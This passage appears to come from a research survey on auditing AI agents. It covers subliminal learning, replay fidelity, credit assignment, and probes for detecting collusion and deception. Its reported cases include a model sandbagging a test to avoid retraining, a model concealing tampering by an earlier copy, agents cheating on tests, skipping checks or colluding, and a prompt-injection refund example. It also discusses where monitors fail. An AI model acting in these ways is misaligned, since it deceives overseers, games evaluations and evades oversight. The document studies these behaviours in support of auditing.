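Suppose a company trains a new model on B's old transcripts, after deleting A's note and every mention of the check. The new model skips the check in 40% of its runs. It has no note in its context, so the auditor has no message to delete. The auditor could instead train a second copy of the same base model on similar transcripts from agents that never read A's note. If this copy skips the check in 15% of its runs, the estimated effect of the data is 25 percentage points. In general, for training data $D$ and a replacement $D'$, the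 effect on action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$P(a \mid \mathrm{train}(D), s) - P(a \mid \mathrm{train}(D'), s)$$

As with messages, the result depends on the replacement. Comparing the new model with the untrained base would mix the influence of A's note with the effects of training on any transcripts at all. To avoid this, Gisler and colleagues trained control students on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. An auditor should also repeat the comparison with several datasets, because *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect's strength varied more between datasets from the same teacher than between training runs on one dataset.

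The auditor also has to test both models in the right context. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student of a teacher that preferred wolves named wolves in 97.9% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training. The rate was 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with a different one. Testing only for the teacher's exact trait can also miss influence. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's preference for emerald can increase a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

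It isn't clear how common subliminal learning is outside experiments. Most of the open-weight experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. They couldn't tell whether this applies to models trained through OpenAI's service, because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training method. If agents' transcripts mention a habit openly, a model trained on them may learn it in the ordinary way, and a reader could find it in the data.

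### When the auditor doesn't know what to look for

A comparison model is most useful when the auditor has a behaviour in mind. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a method called STIFLE for finding an unknown trait. The auditor collects several datasets that one teacher produced for different tasks, trains a separate copy of the base model on each, and records how the weights change. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the skills needed for each task should vary. STIFLE looks for the consistent part:

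$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

$\bar{\Delta}$ is the average change in the weights, and $S$ describes how the changes vary between datasets. Suppose the trait contributes an average of 1 with a variance of 0.01, and a skill contributes an average of 3 with a variance of 3. The skill dominates the average, but dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill.

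The auditor then exaggerates this part of the change and looks at what the model writes. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, models with a large enough change began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the same part in the right amount suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. Egan and colleagues tested only this model, with LoRA and animal preferences that the teacher had in every task. The method always finds some direction, even when there is no trait, so someone has to interpret the result.

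A trait that appears only in certain situations may be harder to find. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained students on the output of sycophantic teachers, which agreed with users' false claims. The training excluded the words that directly expressed agreement or correction. The students still acquired about 63% of the teachers' sycophancy, and four audits failed to detect it in two families of models.

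For such cases, Madl recommends keeping records of which models produced the training data, because checks on the finished model may find nothing. An auditor could also use those records to identify which data to leave out of a comparison model. Anderson warns that if a model exposed to an incident of rogue behaviour later generates training data, some of that behaviour may carry over even after filtering. Outside auditors would usually need the developer's help to test this, since they have neither the training data nor the means to retrain a large model.

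## Whether a rerun reproduces what happened

An investigator who reruns B assumes that B can be put back in the situation it was in before it read A's note. If the restored situation differs from the original, the reruns may mislead the investigator about what happened. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's action on its history should run such an experiment and measure how faithfully it restored the original situation. They would accept a method that takes fewer resources if someone had first validated it against such experiments.

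ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs for testing safety, illustrates how transcripts alone can mislead. In 84.9% of the classified successful attacks, the harmful content arrived in a response from a service the agent had called. But 84.6% of all classified tasks used services to deliver the attack, so the first figure doesn't by itself show that agents trust services too much. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for services as for local files and memory (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02), so there may have been no difference.

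Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to change a history. The table applies each of them to the skipped check.

| Manipulation | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired history | The error becomes correct | The note tells B to run the check |
| Re-attributed content | The words stay the same but the source changes | The note appears to come from B itself |
| Length-matched placebo | Harmless text of equal length takes the note's place | The note is about file names |
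| Injected error | An error appears where there was none | C finds the note, which it never read in the original run |

Researchers had used all four before. For instance, Chen and colleagues, whom Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, moved false claims word for word between a model's own reasoning and messages from users, tools or memory. This changed the model's rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

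### Identical snapshots that behaved differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tested whether restoring a snapshot reproduces the original run. They used a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed program chose the actions instead of a model, so any difference had to come from the environment. At each of 24 points, they saved a snapshot, let the original run continue, and then ran five restored copies.

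The five copies behaved identically at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time.

The cause was the random-number generator. A computer's "random" numbers usually come from a fixed sequence determined by a starting number called a seed. The original run had already used part of its sequence by the time of the snapshot, but the snapshot didn't record its position. Each copy therefore started from the beginning of the sequence and drew the same numbers as the other copies, but different numbers from the original. When the researchers also saved and restored the position, the copies matched the original at all 24 points.

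To check that a restoration is faithful, the auditor needs to compare an unedited copy with the original run. B could do the same thing in all five restorations and still differ from what it did originally. Restoration can also fail silently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, ignored the restored files and kept using a database it had already loaded.

How much this matters for language-model agents is unclear. The final grade for the task was the same in every copy, and the test didn't involve a model that could have reacted to the differences.

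Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measurement of replay agreement in the earlier methods they examined, but two other papers report partial checks. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of failures in groups of agents, compared each request in a replay with the recorded one and stopped the replay if they differed. All 1,608 replays matched up to the point of the change. *The Replay Gap* (2026) repeated 11,702 recorded actions in a fresh environment and got the same return code for all but one. This is weaker evidence, because a return code mainly shows whether a command succeeded, not everything it changed.

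The model is another source of variation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four responses they could compare matched the original exactly. When they did this on a system they controlled, all 34 responses were identical to the originals. But running a model on one's own hardware doesn't always make a rerun identical. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) reports that a replay of an interrupted run, using the same seeds, differed from the part the original had completed. The researchers kept the replay as a separate run instead of attaching its ending to the original.

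Real incidents are harder to restore than experiments. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists the full transcript and snapshots of the files as the minimum investigators need. Even these may not be enough if the agent used live outside services, since a website may respond differently the next day. The post suggests having a language model simulate the missing responses, which could introduce further errors.

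### When the same probabilities are enough

Many audits don't need an exact replay. To find out whether A's note made B more likely to skip the check, an investigator only needs reruns that follow the same probabilities as the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept such reruns as long as the investigator measures the agreement and sets the acceptable margin in advance.

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) shows that if the replay's probability for any outcome is off by at most $\delta$ in each arm, the difference between the arms is off by at most $2\delta$. For B, an error of up to 5 percentage points in each arm would mean the true effect could be anywhere from 35 to 55 points, given the measured effect of 45, and the small number of reruns adds further uncertainty.

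A second bound covers a model that has changed since the original run. If the change shifts the probabilities at each decision by at most $\varepsilon$, and up to $L$ decisions remain, the estimated effect could be off by up to $2L\varepsilon$. A shift of 1 percentage point at each of 20 decisions could cause an error of 40 points, almost as large as the effect of A's note. This is the worst case, and errors that affect both arms equally would cancel out. If the developer has withdrawn the model, a rerun may be impossible.

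Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how much the number of reproduced runs depends on the standard for reproduction. They reran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs of an old set of GPT-4o agents in AppWorld, without asking a model for new choices. Under the original settings, as far as they could reconstruct them, 42 runs reproduced every printed output, every database change and the final verdict. Resetting the random-number generator before each step raised this to 68. When they ignored the printed outputs, the counts rose to 66 and 70, respectively.

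Most of the mismatches under the original settings were in text about when login tokens expired. A strict test would have rejected 25 runs for this reason, although at least 24 of them ended with the same database changes and verdict. However, an agent might react to the different text, and a replay of fixed code can't show whether it would.

A looser standard can also miss a difference that matters later. One run passed every check under both methods, even though the agent received 20 different login tokens with the original settings and the same token each time with the resets. Liu and Lu then logged out with the latest token and tried to add a playlist with the first one. This worked with the original settings but failed with the resets, because logging out had cancelled the only token. An auditor therefore has to consider what the agent might do next when choosing what to compare.

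A single rerun can mislead even after a faithful restoration. In *The Replay Gap*, the researchers switched some agents to a different model partway through a task and let others continue unchanged. They measured how much the agents' later actions diverged, on a scale where 0 means identical actions. The unchanged agents diverged by averages of 0.09 to 0.72, depending on the setting. The switched agents diverged by 0.58 to 0.95, and by more than the matching unchanged agents in every comparison. Without the unchanged agents, the researchers would have attributed too much of the divergence to the switch.

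Matching probabilities can also be used to estimate whether B's skip in the original run depended on A's note. In 100 reruns with the note, B would skip the check about 60 times, and in 100 without it, about 15 times. So at most 15 of the 60 skips would have happened anyway, and at least 45 of them, or 75%, depended on the note. If the original run was typical, there is at least a 75% chance that B would have run the check without the note, although 20 reruns in each arm give only a rough estimate.

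An exact replay could narrow this down by removing the note while keeping every random draw the same. But Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that a language model's two runs soon contain different text, which makes their random draws hard to match.

### Direct and total effects

A faithful rerun can still measure only part of A's influence. Suppose A also shortened the check's time limit in a settings file, so the check often fails to finish. The table shows how often B would skip the check in each combination.

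| | Normal time limit | Shortened time limit |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 15% | 40% |
| Note | 60% | 80% |

B originally faced both the note and the shortened time limit. Deleting only the note from B's input lowers the rate from 80% to 40%, a direct effect of 40 percentage points. Undoing everything A did lowers the rate from 80% to 15%, a total effect of 65 points. To detect the other 25 points, an investigator would need to start the rerun before A acted or restore the original time limit as well as deleting the note.

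Changing only the history can also create a situation that would never have occurred. If A always leaves a note when it changes the time limit, an agent that finds a shortened limit without a note is in an unfamiliar situation, and its behaviour may be weak evidence about the original run.

Changes to the environment can substantially affect agents' later work, and editing a transcript does not undo them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the earlier work, but 36.5% when they started from the version left by earlier attempts.

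An agent's own past actions can carry influence in the same way. Lorè and colleagues, whose small models played ten-round games, took 38,400 decisions from games with messages and recalculated the probability of each action under seven versions of the latest message, ranging from the real one to none at all. They kept the earlier history fixed. If a player chooses an action with probability $p$ in one round and $p'$ in the next, the probability of switching is

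$$p(1-p') + (1-p)p'$$

For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a 26% chance of switching. The researchers compared these chances with and without the latest message. They had also run separate games from the start, with and without messages, and counted how often the players actually switched.

| Model | Reduction in switching from the latest message (points) | Reduction over whole games (points) |
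|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.9 | 83.2 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | −0.8 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.4 | 14.5 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 4.4 | 8.3 |

For Granite, deleting the latest message made almost no difference, yet playing whole games with messages reduced switching by 73.5 points. The two measures aren't identical, but that can't explain so large a gap. Lorè and colleagues think the effect over whole games probably depended on earlier messages and the accumulated history. Deleting the latest message would still leave Granite with a history of steady play, which it could continue.

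The researchers also replayed whole games, removing a component of a player's activations each time that player chose an action. This component distinguished messages about mutual benefit from selfish ones. Removing it at one layer of Qwen raised switching from 6% to 70%. The altered choices became part of the history for later rounds, so this figure includes effects that a test of one decision would miss. However, the researchers didn't test whether removing a random component would also disrupt play.

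A norm could persist in the same way. An auditor who reran each agent without its latest message might find almost no effect, even if the messages had established the norm over time. Rerunning the whole population without messages would show their combined effect, but it would take a lot of compute and would not identify which messages had mattered in the original run.

### Finding the step that mattered

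Shah's Causal Agent Replay is an open-source tool for finding the step in an agent's run that caused a bad outcome. In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund is the visible mistake, but the agent had already decided to issue it in an earlier step.

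The tool keeps every step before a chosen one fixed, has the model redo that step, and lets the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times and measures how often the bad outcome occurs. It can also force a particular action, replace the response to a tool call, edit the history or switch to another model.

Redoing an early step means redoing every later one too, which can make an irrelevant step look important. Suppose only the second of three steps matters, and the agent gets it wrong 30% of the time. It made that mistake in the original run. Redoing the first step gives the agent another chance at the second, so the failure rate falls from 100% to 30%. Redoing the second step also lowers it to 30%, but redoing the third leaves it at 100%. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step with a clear effect, which here is the second.

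This rule doesn't work for failures that need two mistakes. Suppose an agent fails only if it gets both of two steps wrong, and each step goes wrong 30% of the time when rerun. If both original mistakes are kept, the agent always fails. If one is kept, it fails 30% of the time, and if neither is, 9%. Each mistake therefore seems to account for 70 percentage points of the failure rate, but the two together account for only 91, not 140.

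Shah divides the credit with Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the causes in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the outcome. In the example, each of the two mistakes raises the failure rate by 21 points if it is added first and by 70 if it is added second, for an average of 45.5. The two averages add up to the full 91-point increase.

Shah tested the tool on synthetic models with known causes. In one model, two steps had to go wrong together to cause a failure. The tool assigned them values of 0.44 and 0.45, and assigned almost none to a third step. The values for all the steps summed to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91. In another model, the tool identified the single decisive step. These tests show that the calculations work, but not that the tool finds the right step in real agents' runs. The demonstrations used simulated tools, and Shah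 considers real tools with side effects out of scope.

### When either message would have been enough

A test that deletes one message at a time can miss influence when there is a backup cause. Suppose agents A and D both post notes advising B to skip a check, and B skips it if it finds at least one of the notes. Deleting either note alone changes nothing, but deleting both makes B run the check.

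Shapley values avoid this problem. If $v$ is B's probability of skipping the check with a given set of notes in place, the value for A's note is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(A,D) - v(D)\right]$$

Here the value is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½, and D's note also gets ½. But if B skipped the check only after finding both notes, each note would still get ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½. An auditor can't tell from the values alone whether either note was enough or both were necessary, so they should also report B's behaviour with each combination of notes.

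The values also don't show which note caused B to skip the check. B might have read A's note and stopped looking, but would have gone on to find D's if A's had been missing. Each note would still get ½, although B never read D's. The trace could show which notes B opened. The auditor could then delete A's note and keep B from reading D's, as in the original run, and B would run the check. If B had read both notes before deciding, deletion couldn't show which one caused it to skip the check, although tracing B's activations might show which note it had relied on.

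Assigning credit to individual posts becomes harder as a norm spreads. If 40 agents post the same advice and any one post is enough to produce the behavior being audited, each post gets a Shapley value of 1/40, including the one that started the norm. To give the first post credit for the 39 that followed, the auditor would have to rerun the agents that wrote them too. Calculating exact values would also mean considering more than a trillion combinations of posts, so Shah's tool and others like it estimate the values from a random sample of orderings.

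Researchers have found real cases of one cause masking another. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues had Kimi K2.5 improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. The company's files revealed that its main client used its product to monitor ethnic minorities. The model disclosed concerns about this to the investors in 65% of runs. Changing the country to Sweden lowered the rate only to 59%, a difference that could have been chance. But after the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. The country did affect disclosure, but the other reasons had largely masked its effect.

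### What an edit really changes

Singh and colleagues investigated several kinds of suspicious behaviour and found that editing the prompt or environment was by far the best way to test an explanation, but that it was often hard to tell what an edit had changed.

In one experiment, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test after reading that a score above 50% would lead to retraining that removed its abilities. Its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score. The researchers added a sentence explaining that they wanted to measure its maximum ability, but the rate of deliberate failure fell only from 60.5% to 34.9%. In many runs, R1 read the sentence but decided that the warning took priority. More thorough edits brought the rate below 7%. An auditor who stopped at the first edit might have wrongly blamed much of the behaviour on a desire for self-preservation.

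An edit can also introduce a new cause. Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated at guessing a secret number by opening the file that contained it. When the researchers presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious test, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model also became more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The serious framing may therefore have raised cheating by more than the measured 20 points.

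In another case, Singh and colleagues gave R1 a note that appeared to come from an earlier copy of itself. In the note, the copy said it had made a test too easy, to keep the model from being used in autonomous weapons, and had then hidden this. When the researchers asked R1 whether it had noticed anything suspicious, it concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. When they attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing developer instead, the rate fell to 7.4%. No other model they tested showed such a large drop.

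Changing the source could have affected R1 in at least two ways. R1 might have tended to act consistently with its earlier copy, or it might have treated the copy's account as more credible. Its reasoning questioned the note at similar rates, 12.2% when the note came from the copy and 16.6% when it came from the developer, so a difference in credibility was unlikely to explain the drop. When the researchers had R1 rewrite its reasoning without sentences about the earlier copy's identity, concealment fell to 33.0%. Removing a line from the copy's note expressing hope that the reader would understand also reduced concealment, so the note's wording mattered as well as its source.

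Singh and colleagues had no independent record of why R1 acted as it did. For this reason, *Model Incrimination*, a paper on six such environments, uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence. To apply that standard to A's note, an auditor would delete the note, reverse its advice and change its author in separate reruns, and read B's reasoning each time to see how B had understood the edit.

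## Whether a probe detects a decision or only an instruction

An auditor who can't restore B's original situation might use a probe to find out whether B had decided to skip the check. But a high score might mean only that B had read A's note. Mohsin and Rahman found this problem in earlier tests of collusion probes, in which researchers had told every colluder to collude and had never given that instruction to an honest agent. A probe could therefore separate the two groups by detecting the instruction, whether or not an agent meant to follow it.

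The safeguards in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* couldn't have shown whether the probe detected a decision or only the instruction. Its control test split the honest agents into two halves, but neither half had received the instruction. Runs with refusals could have exposed the problem, but the researchers had discarded them.

### Agents that refuse

Mohsin and Rahman built a benchmark of 2,500 committee episodes and 1,476 code-review episodes. The committee episodes reuse the 50 scenarios from the earlier work. In each one, three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B discuss two options for four rounds and then vote. During the first three rounds, some copies, the colluders, receive a private instruction to steer the group towards the worse option without revealing it. If there are several colluders, they can also message one another privately. In the code-review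 episodes, colluders try to win approval for a change with a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check.

The important addition is a group of refusers, which receive the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a note that they have decided not to take part. They refused in 681 of their 706 private replies. Agents in other added groups coordinate privately for an honest reason, or openly favour the option that colluders would push. Mohsin and Rahman added these groups after a probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on a first version of the benchmark but scored failed attempts as high as successful ones. They also wrote every instruction in five ways and tested each probe only on scenarios and wordings absent from its training data.

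They then trained a probe using the earlier method, with colluders as positive examples and honest agents as negative ones. The probe couldn't tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). They also wrote their own version of AcMAS, which detects unusual activations, because Xu and colleagues had not released their code. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of the honest coordinators, who also had a private instruction, but only 19% of agents without one.

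A stronger probe, trained with refusers and the other harmless groups as negative examples, separated colluders from refusers perfectly. However, it could have done so by detecting the instruction and whether the refusal note was also present. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the agents' input and had the model process the same public messages again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in three other tests, to 0.75 on code review, 0.77 with Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B. Part of the drop may be because the probe had not been trained on input with the instruction cut out.

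Another comparison avoids that problem because it does not change the input. In some episodes, colluders received the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the worse option. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the stronger probe flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% of those in which colluders acted and 5% of those with refusers.

### The same problem in other probes

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found something similar in single models. Kumar told Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and trained probes to tell the two conditions apart. In 29–41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer anyway. In the two model sizes where Kumar checked, the probe detected these cases as well as it detected actual lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. The model may have intended to lie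 in these cases and failed, so the result doesn't prove that the probe detected only the instruction.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how closely the two possible labels match. If half of the examples have a deceptive instruction, "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied" at a rate of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

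where $d$ is how often the model lies under each instruction. If it never lies when told to be honest and lies 65% of the time when told to deceive, the labels agree in 82.5% of cases. If it always obeys, they agree every time, and no test on those examples can show which one a probe has learned. Discarding every run in which a colluder disobeys creates this situation.

A probe may score well without detecting even the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman trained a classifier on message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size, without any access to the model. It separated colluders from ordinary agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but colluders from refusers with only 0.54. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports a similar result for attacks that hide instructions in the text an agent reads. Seven numbers describing position and length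 gave an AUROC of at least 0.91 on the standard test, but only 0.65–0.75 when attacked conversations were compared with copies of the same conversations without the attack. The probes had a median AUROC of 0.87–0.90 on this harder test, so they had also learned something about the attack.

### What the vote gives away and the discussion leaves out

Mohsin and Rahman also objected to scoring committees after the vote, as the earlier benchmark did. An attempt counted as successful only if every colluder voted for the planned option, so the votes reveal the answer. A rule that flags any episode with a vote for that option had an AUROC of 0.990. The rule detects nothing before the vote, and the scores of language models that read the discussion fell from 0.97 to 0.67. Mohsin and Rahman therefore scored every attempt before the vote, including the failed ones.

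When attempts are scored before the vote, the discussion may also reveal little. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the planned option in public. Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label the option each message favoured, and its labels matched the majority view of three people for 97% of 60 sampled messages. A classifier that used these labels detected only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the stronger probe detected 86%.

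Mohsin and Rahman treat the 5% as a ceiling for monitors that read agents' public positions. Other text monitors exceeded it in the same test. A classifier based on word counts caught 20% and a language model caught 25%, so the wording evidently held some evidence that the positions didn't. But much of the probe's advantage came from information that these text monitors never had. When Mohsin and Rahman gave a word-count classifier the agents' prompts and private messages, it caught 49%.

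### Separating the instruction, the goal and the decision

An agent can receive an instruction without adopting the goal it describes. It can also have a goal without an instruction, if training put the goal in its weights, and it can have a goal without deciding to act on it. Mohsin and Rahman set out which of the three (instruction, goal and decision) differ in each comparison. The agents' written output can differ in every comparison, so the table omits it from the middle column.

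| Comparison | What else differs | What a high AUROC could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and honest agents | Instruction, goal and decision | Any of these |
| Colluders and refusers | Refusal note, goal and decision | Any of these |
| Colluders and refusers, with the instruction and private messages removed | Nothing in the input | What the agents wrote |
| Colluders with the same prompt who did and didn't act | Decision | The decision |
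| Agents free to choose who joined and who refused | Decision | The decision |
| Agents trained to collude and agents trained to be honest, without an instruction | Weights, goal and decision | The goal, the decision or another trace of training |
| Any groups scored after the vote | Outcome | The outcome |

Two of the rows seem to isolate the decision, but neither is a controlled experiment, because the researchers inferred each decision from what the agent did and couldn't assign decisions at random. For example, agents may have joined more often when the reason for colluding was persuasive, and a probe might then have learned to detect persuasive reasons rather than decisions. Mohsin and Rahman therefore rely on conclusions that several comparisons support.

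### Probes trained on free choices

To train a probe on decisions, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the collusion instruction and told them they could choose whether to follow it. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. The stronger probe from the earlier tests scored the joiners higher, but even the refusers averaged 2.2 standard deviations above the mean for harmless messages.

The researchers then trained a new "decision probe" to separate the refusers from the 674 clearest joiners, which had agreed in private and voted for the planned option. On new scenarios its AUROC was 0.98. It separated the original colluders from the original refusers with an AUROC of 0.93, which fell to 0.73 without the instruction and private messages. The 0.73 is better than the stronger probe's 0.61, but it depends on how the researchers defined joining. When they used only the votes, the decision probe's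 AUROC was 0.81 with the instruction and private messages and 0.62 without them.

The 0.73 result is evidence that agents' decisions leave a trace, though a reader might also be able to find it in the text. With the private material removed, the activations depend only on text that a reader could also see, so the probe must be detecting something in how the agents wrote. When the private messages are present, the probe may partly be detecting that an agent agreed in them, since its worst false alarms were for honest agents that had agreed to coordinate in private.

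Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, studied choices that a single model made without an instruction to deceive. Llama-3.1-70B received scenarios that gave it an incentive to mislead a user, and a language model judged whether it had. A probe applied to the reply separated deceptive replies from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.98, but a probe applied just before the reply began reached only 0.60. The model may not have settled on deceiving until it started writing, or the probe may have depended on the deceptive text itself. Probes trained on these uninstructed cases also detected instructed deception almost perfectly (0.999), while probes trained on instructed deception did less well on the uninstructed cases (0.92).

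*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on agents that had a secret side task from the start but didn't begin it immediately. It counted the steps before the sabotage as negative examples. A probe that detected only the instruction would have scored those steps highly too, yet the probe's overall AUROC was 0.987 in one set of environments. In an example episode, its score crossed the alarm threshold at the step where the sabotage began. But the negative examples also included steps by honest agents, so the overall AUROC doesn't show how well the probe separated the steps before sabotage from those after it began.

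Another reason to doubt that the probe detects a decision is that it may be detecting a false statement about a past action. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". Once the sabotage has started, "no" is a lie about something already in the transcript. Detecting that lie is useful for monitoring, but it happens after the decision.

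### Goals without an instruction

Mohsin and Rahman also tested whether probes could find a goal that was in no agent's prompt. They trained one set of added weights on the replies of colluders who had acted, after removing the instruction from the input, and another set on the replies of honest coordinators. They then gave every agent the same honest prompt in ten new scenarios. In a pilot, agents with the colluders' weights voted for the worse option 96% of the time, while agents with the coordinators' weights or the original model never did.

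The stronger probe separated the two trained groups with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.93 for the decision probe and 0.81 for the best text classifier. On messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the worse option, the two probes reached 0.99 and 0.89. When the researchers also excluded messages written after a colluder had argued for it in private, only 133 messages from the colluding agents remained. The stronger probe still reached 0.97, but the decision probe fell to 0.67, with an interval that extended down to chance.

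These results show that the stronger probe doesn't depend on an instruction. They don't establish that it detects the goal, because training on colluders' replies could have left other traces in the weights, such as a habit of phrasing. The alarm thresholds also didn't carry over. At the threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, the stronger probe flagged every group with colluding agents but also 21% of the groups with honest weights. The decision probe had no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups.

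Hollinsworth and colleagues also ruled out differences in the text, using two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, although only one had been trained to have it. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure and contained the same denial. A probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials, so the activations contained information about the models that a reader couldn't have gotten from the transcripts.

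Intervening on a model's activations helps show whether the model uses what a probe detects. Mohsin and Rahman erased the stronger probe's direction from colluders' activations while the colluders wrote. Successful collusion fell from 41% of attempts to 26%, compared with 43% when they erased a random direction. But adding the direction to refusers' activations didn't make them collude, even in amounts large enough to garble the text. The direction seems to contribute to collusion but not to be enough to cause it.

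Mohsin and Rahman interpret the direction as mostly representing an active goal that the agent hasn't refused. This would explain why the probe flags colluders that never act, and why it responds to a goal in the weights. They acknowledge that they haven't tested this directly.

### What a 45% detection rate means in use

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the decision probe at first caught only 19% of committee attempts before the vote. Adding more kinds of harmless agents to its training raised this to 45%. Suppose an operator uses this version to monitor 10,000 groups of agents, 20 of which are colluding. It would catch about 9 of the 20 and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 12 would be correct. At a stricter 0.1% false-alarm rate, this version caught 24% of attempts, so the operator would find about 5 of the 20 groups, with about 10 false alarms.

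The decision probe was less useful as a monitor than its AUROC of 0.91 might suggest. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for false statements by agents where this gap was even larger. That probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate.

More training data of the same kind may not help. Mohsin and Rahman trained the decision probe on increasing numbers of joiners, up to all 1,802, and saw little or no improvement. They attribute this to the strength of the signal in a model of this size and to the harmless examples used for comparison.

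A probe that detects instructions can still be useful when an auditor can't see what an agent has read, for instance if an attacker has slipped an instruction into its input. *BASIS* (2026) describes a monitor for such attacks that uses one probe to detect whether the input contains a hidden instruction and another to predict whether the model will follow it. Using both probes greatly reduced unnecessary refusals when an attack was present but wouldn't have worked.

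### What this implies for influence

Suppose 100 agents read A's note and 30 of them start skipping the check. A probe that responds to the advice in the note might flag nearly all 100, and an auditor who counted every flagged agent as having adopted the norm would overestimate how far it had spread. A probe that responds to the decision to skip the check would be closer to what the auditor wants to measure, but it might miss more than half of the 30.

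The evidence is weaker for norms that arise without instructions. Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to other researchers' episodes, in which agents had begun to collude without being told to. The probe did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), while a simple word-count classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly.

When a probe detects something could still help an auditor decide what to investigate. When Mohsin and Rahman ran the stronger probe during the discussion, it detected 93% of attempts, usually in the round when the instruction arrived. If B's score rose sharply just after it read A's note, the auditor would have a reason to rerun B without the note.

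The score alone wouldn't show that A was responsible. The same direction responded both to goals from a prompt and to goals from training, so B might already have had the goal and scored highly without reading the note.

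## Whether a norm was copied or arose separately in each agent

A log can make a norm look as if it spread from one agent when the others did not copy it. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) describe an example in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* In 20 teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, a scripted agent announced in the team chat that it had cheated on a coding test, and all its teammates then submitted cheats of their own. None of the 60 teammates had read the announcement. Across all versions of the experiment, 155 of 180 agents running this model had written the cheat before their first test run, and the scripted agent never posted until after that run.

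The agents arrived at the same cheat separately, as copies of one model facing the same kind of task. An auditor could rule out copying because the log recorded who opened the chat, and the agents had not. If they had, the order of events alone could not have established whether the announcement influenced them.

### What the order of adoption can't show

Shalizi and Thomas proved that observation alone can't generally separate copying from selection. They also showed that one agent's behaviour can predict another's better than the reverse, even without influence. Suppose B reads A's posts but A never reads B's, and A's behaviour predicts B's next action better than B's predicts A's. Attributing this difference to influence assumes that a common cause would affect both agents equally. But Shalizi and Thomas found such asymmetries in a simulated network where nobody influenced anybody. They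 can arise when the individuals whom others follow differ systematically from their followers in a hidden trait that affects behaviour differently at different levels.

Copying can also be mistaken for the effect of a shared trait. If a habit spreads by copying among similar individuals, a trait that has no effect on the habit can still predict who has it. An auditor who finds that most agents with a certain prompt have adopted a norm therefore can't conclude that the prompt caused it.

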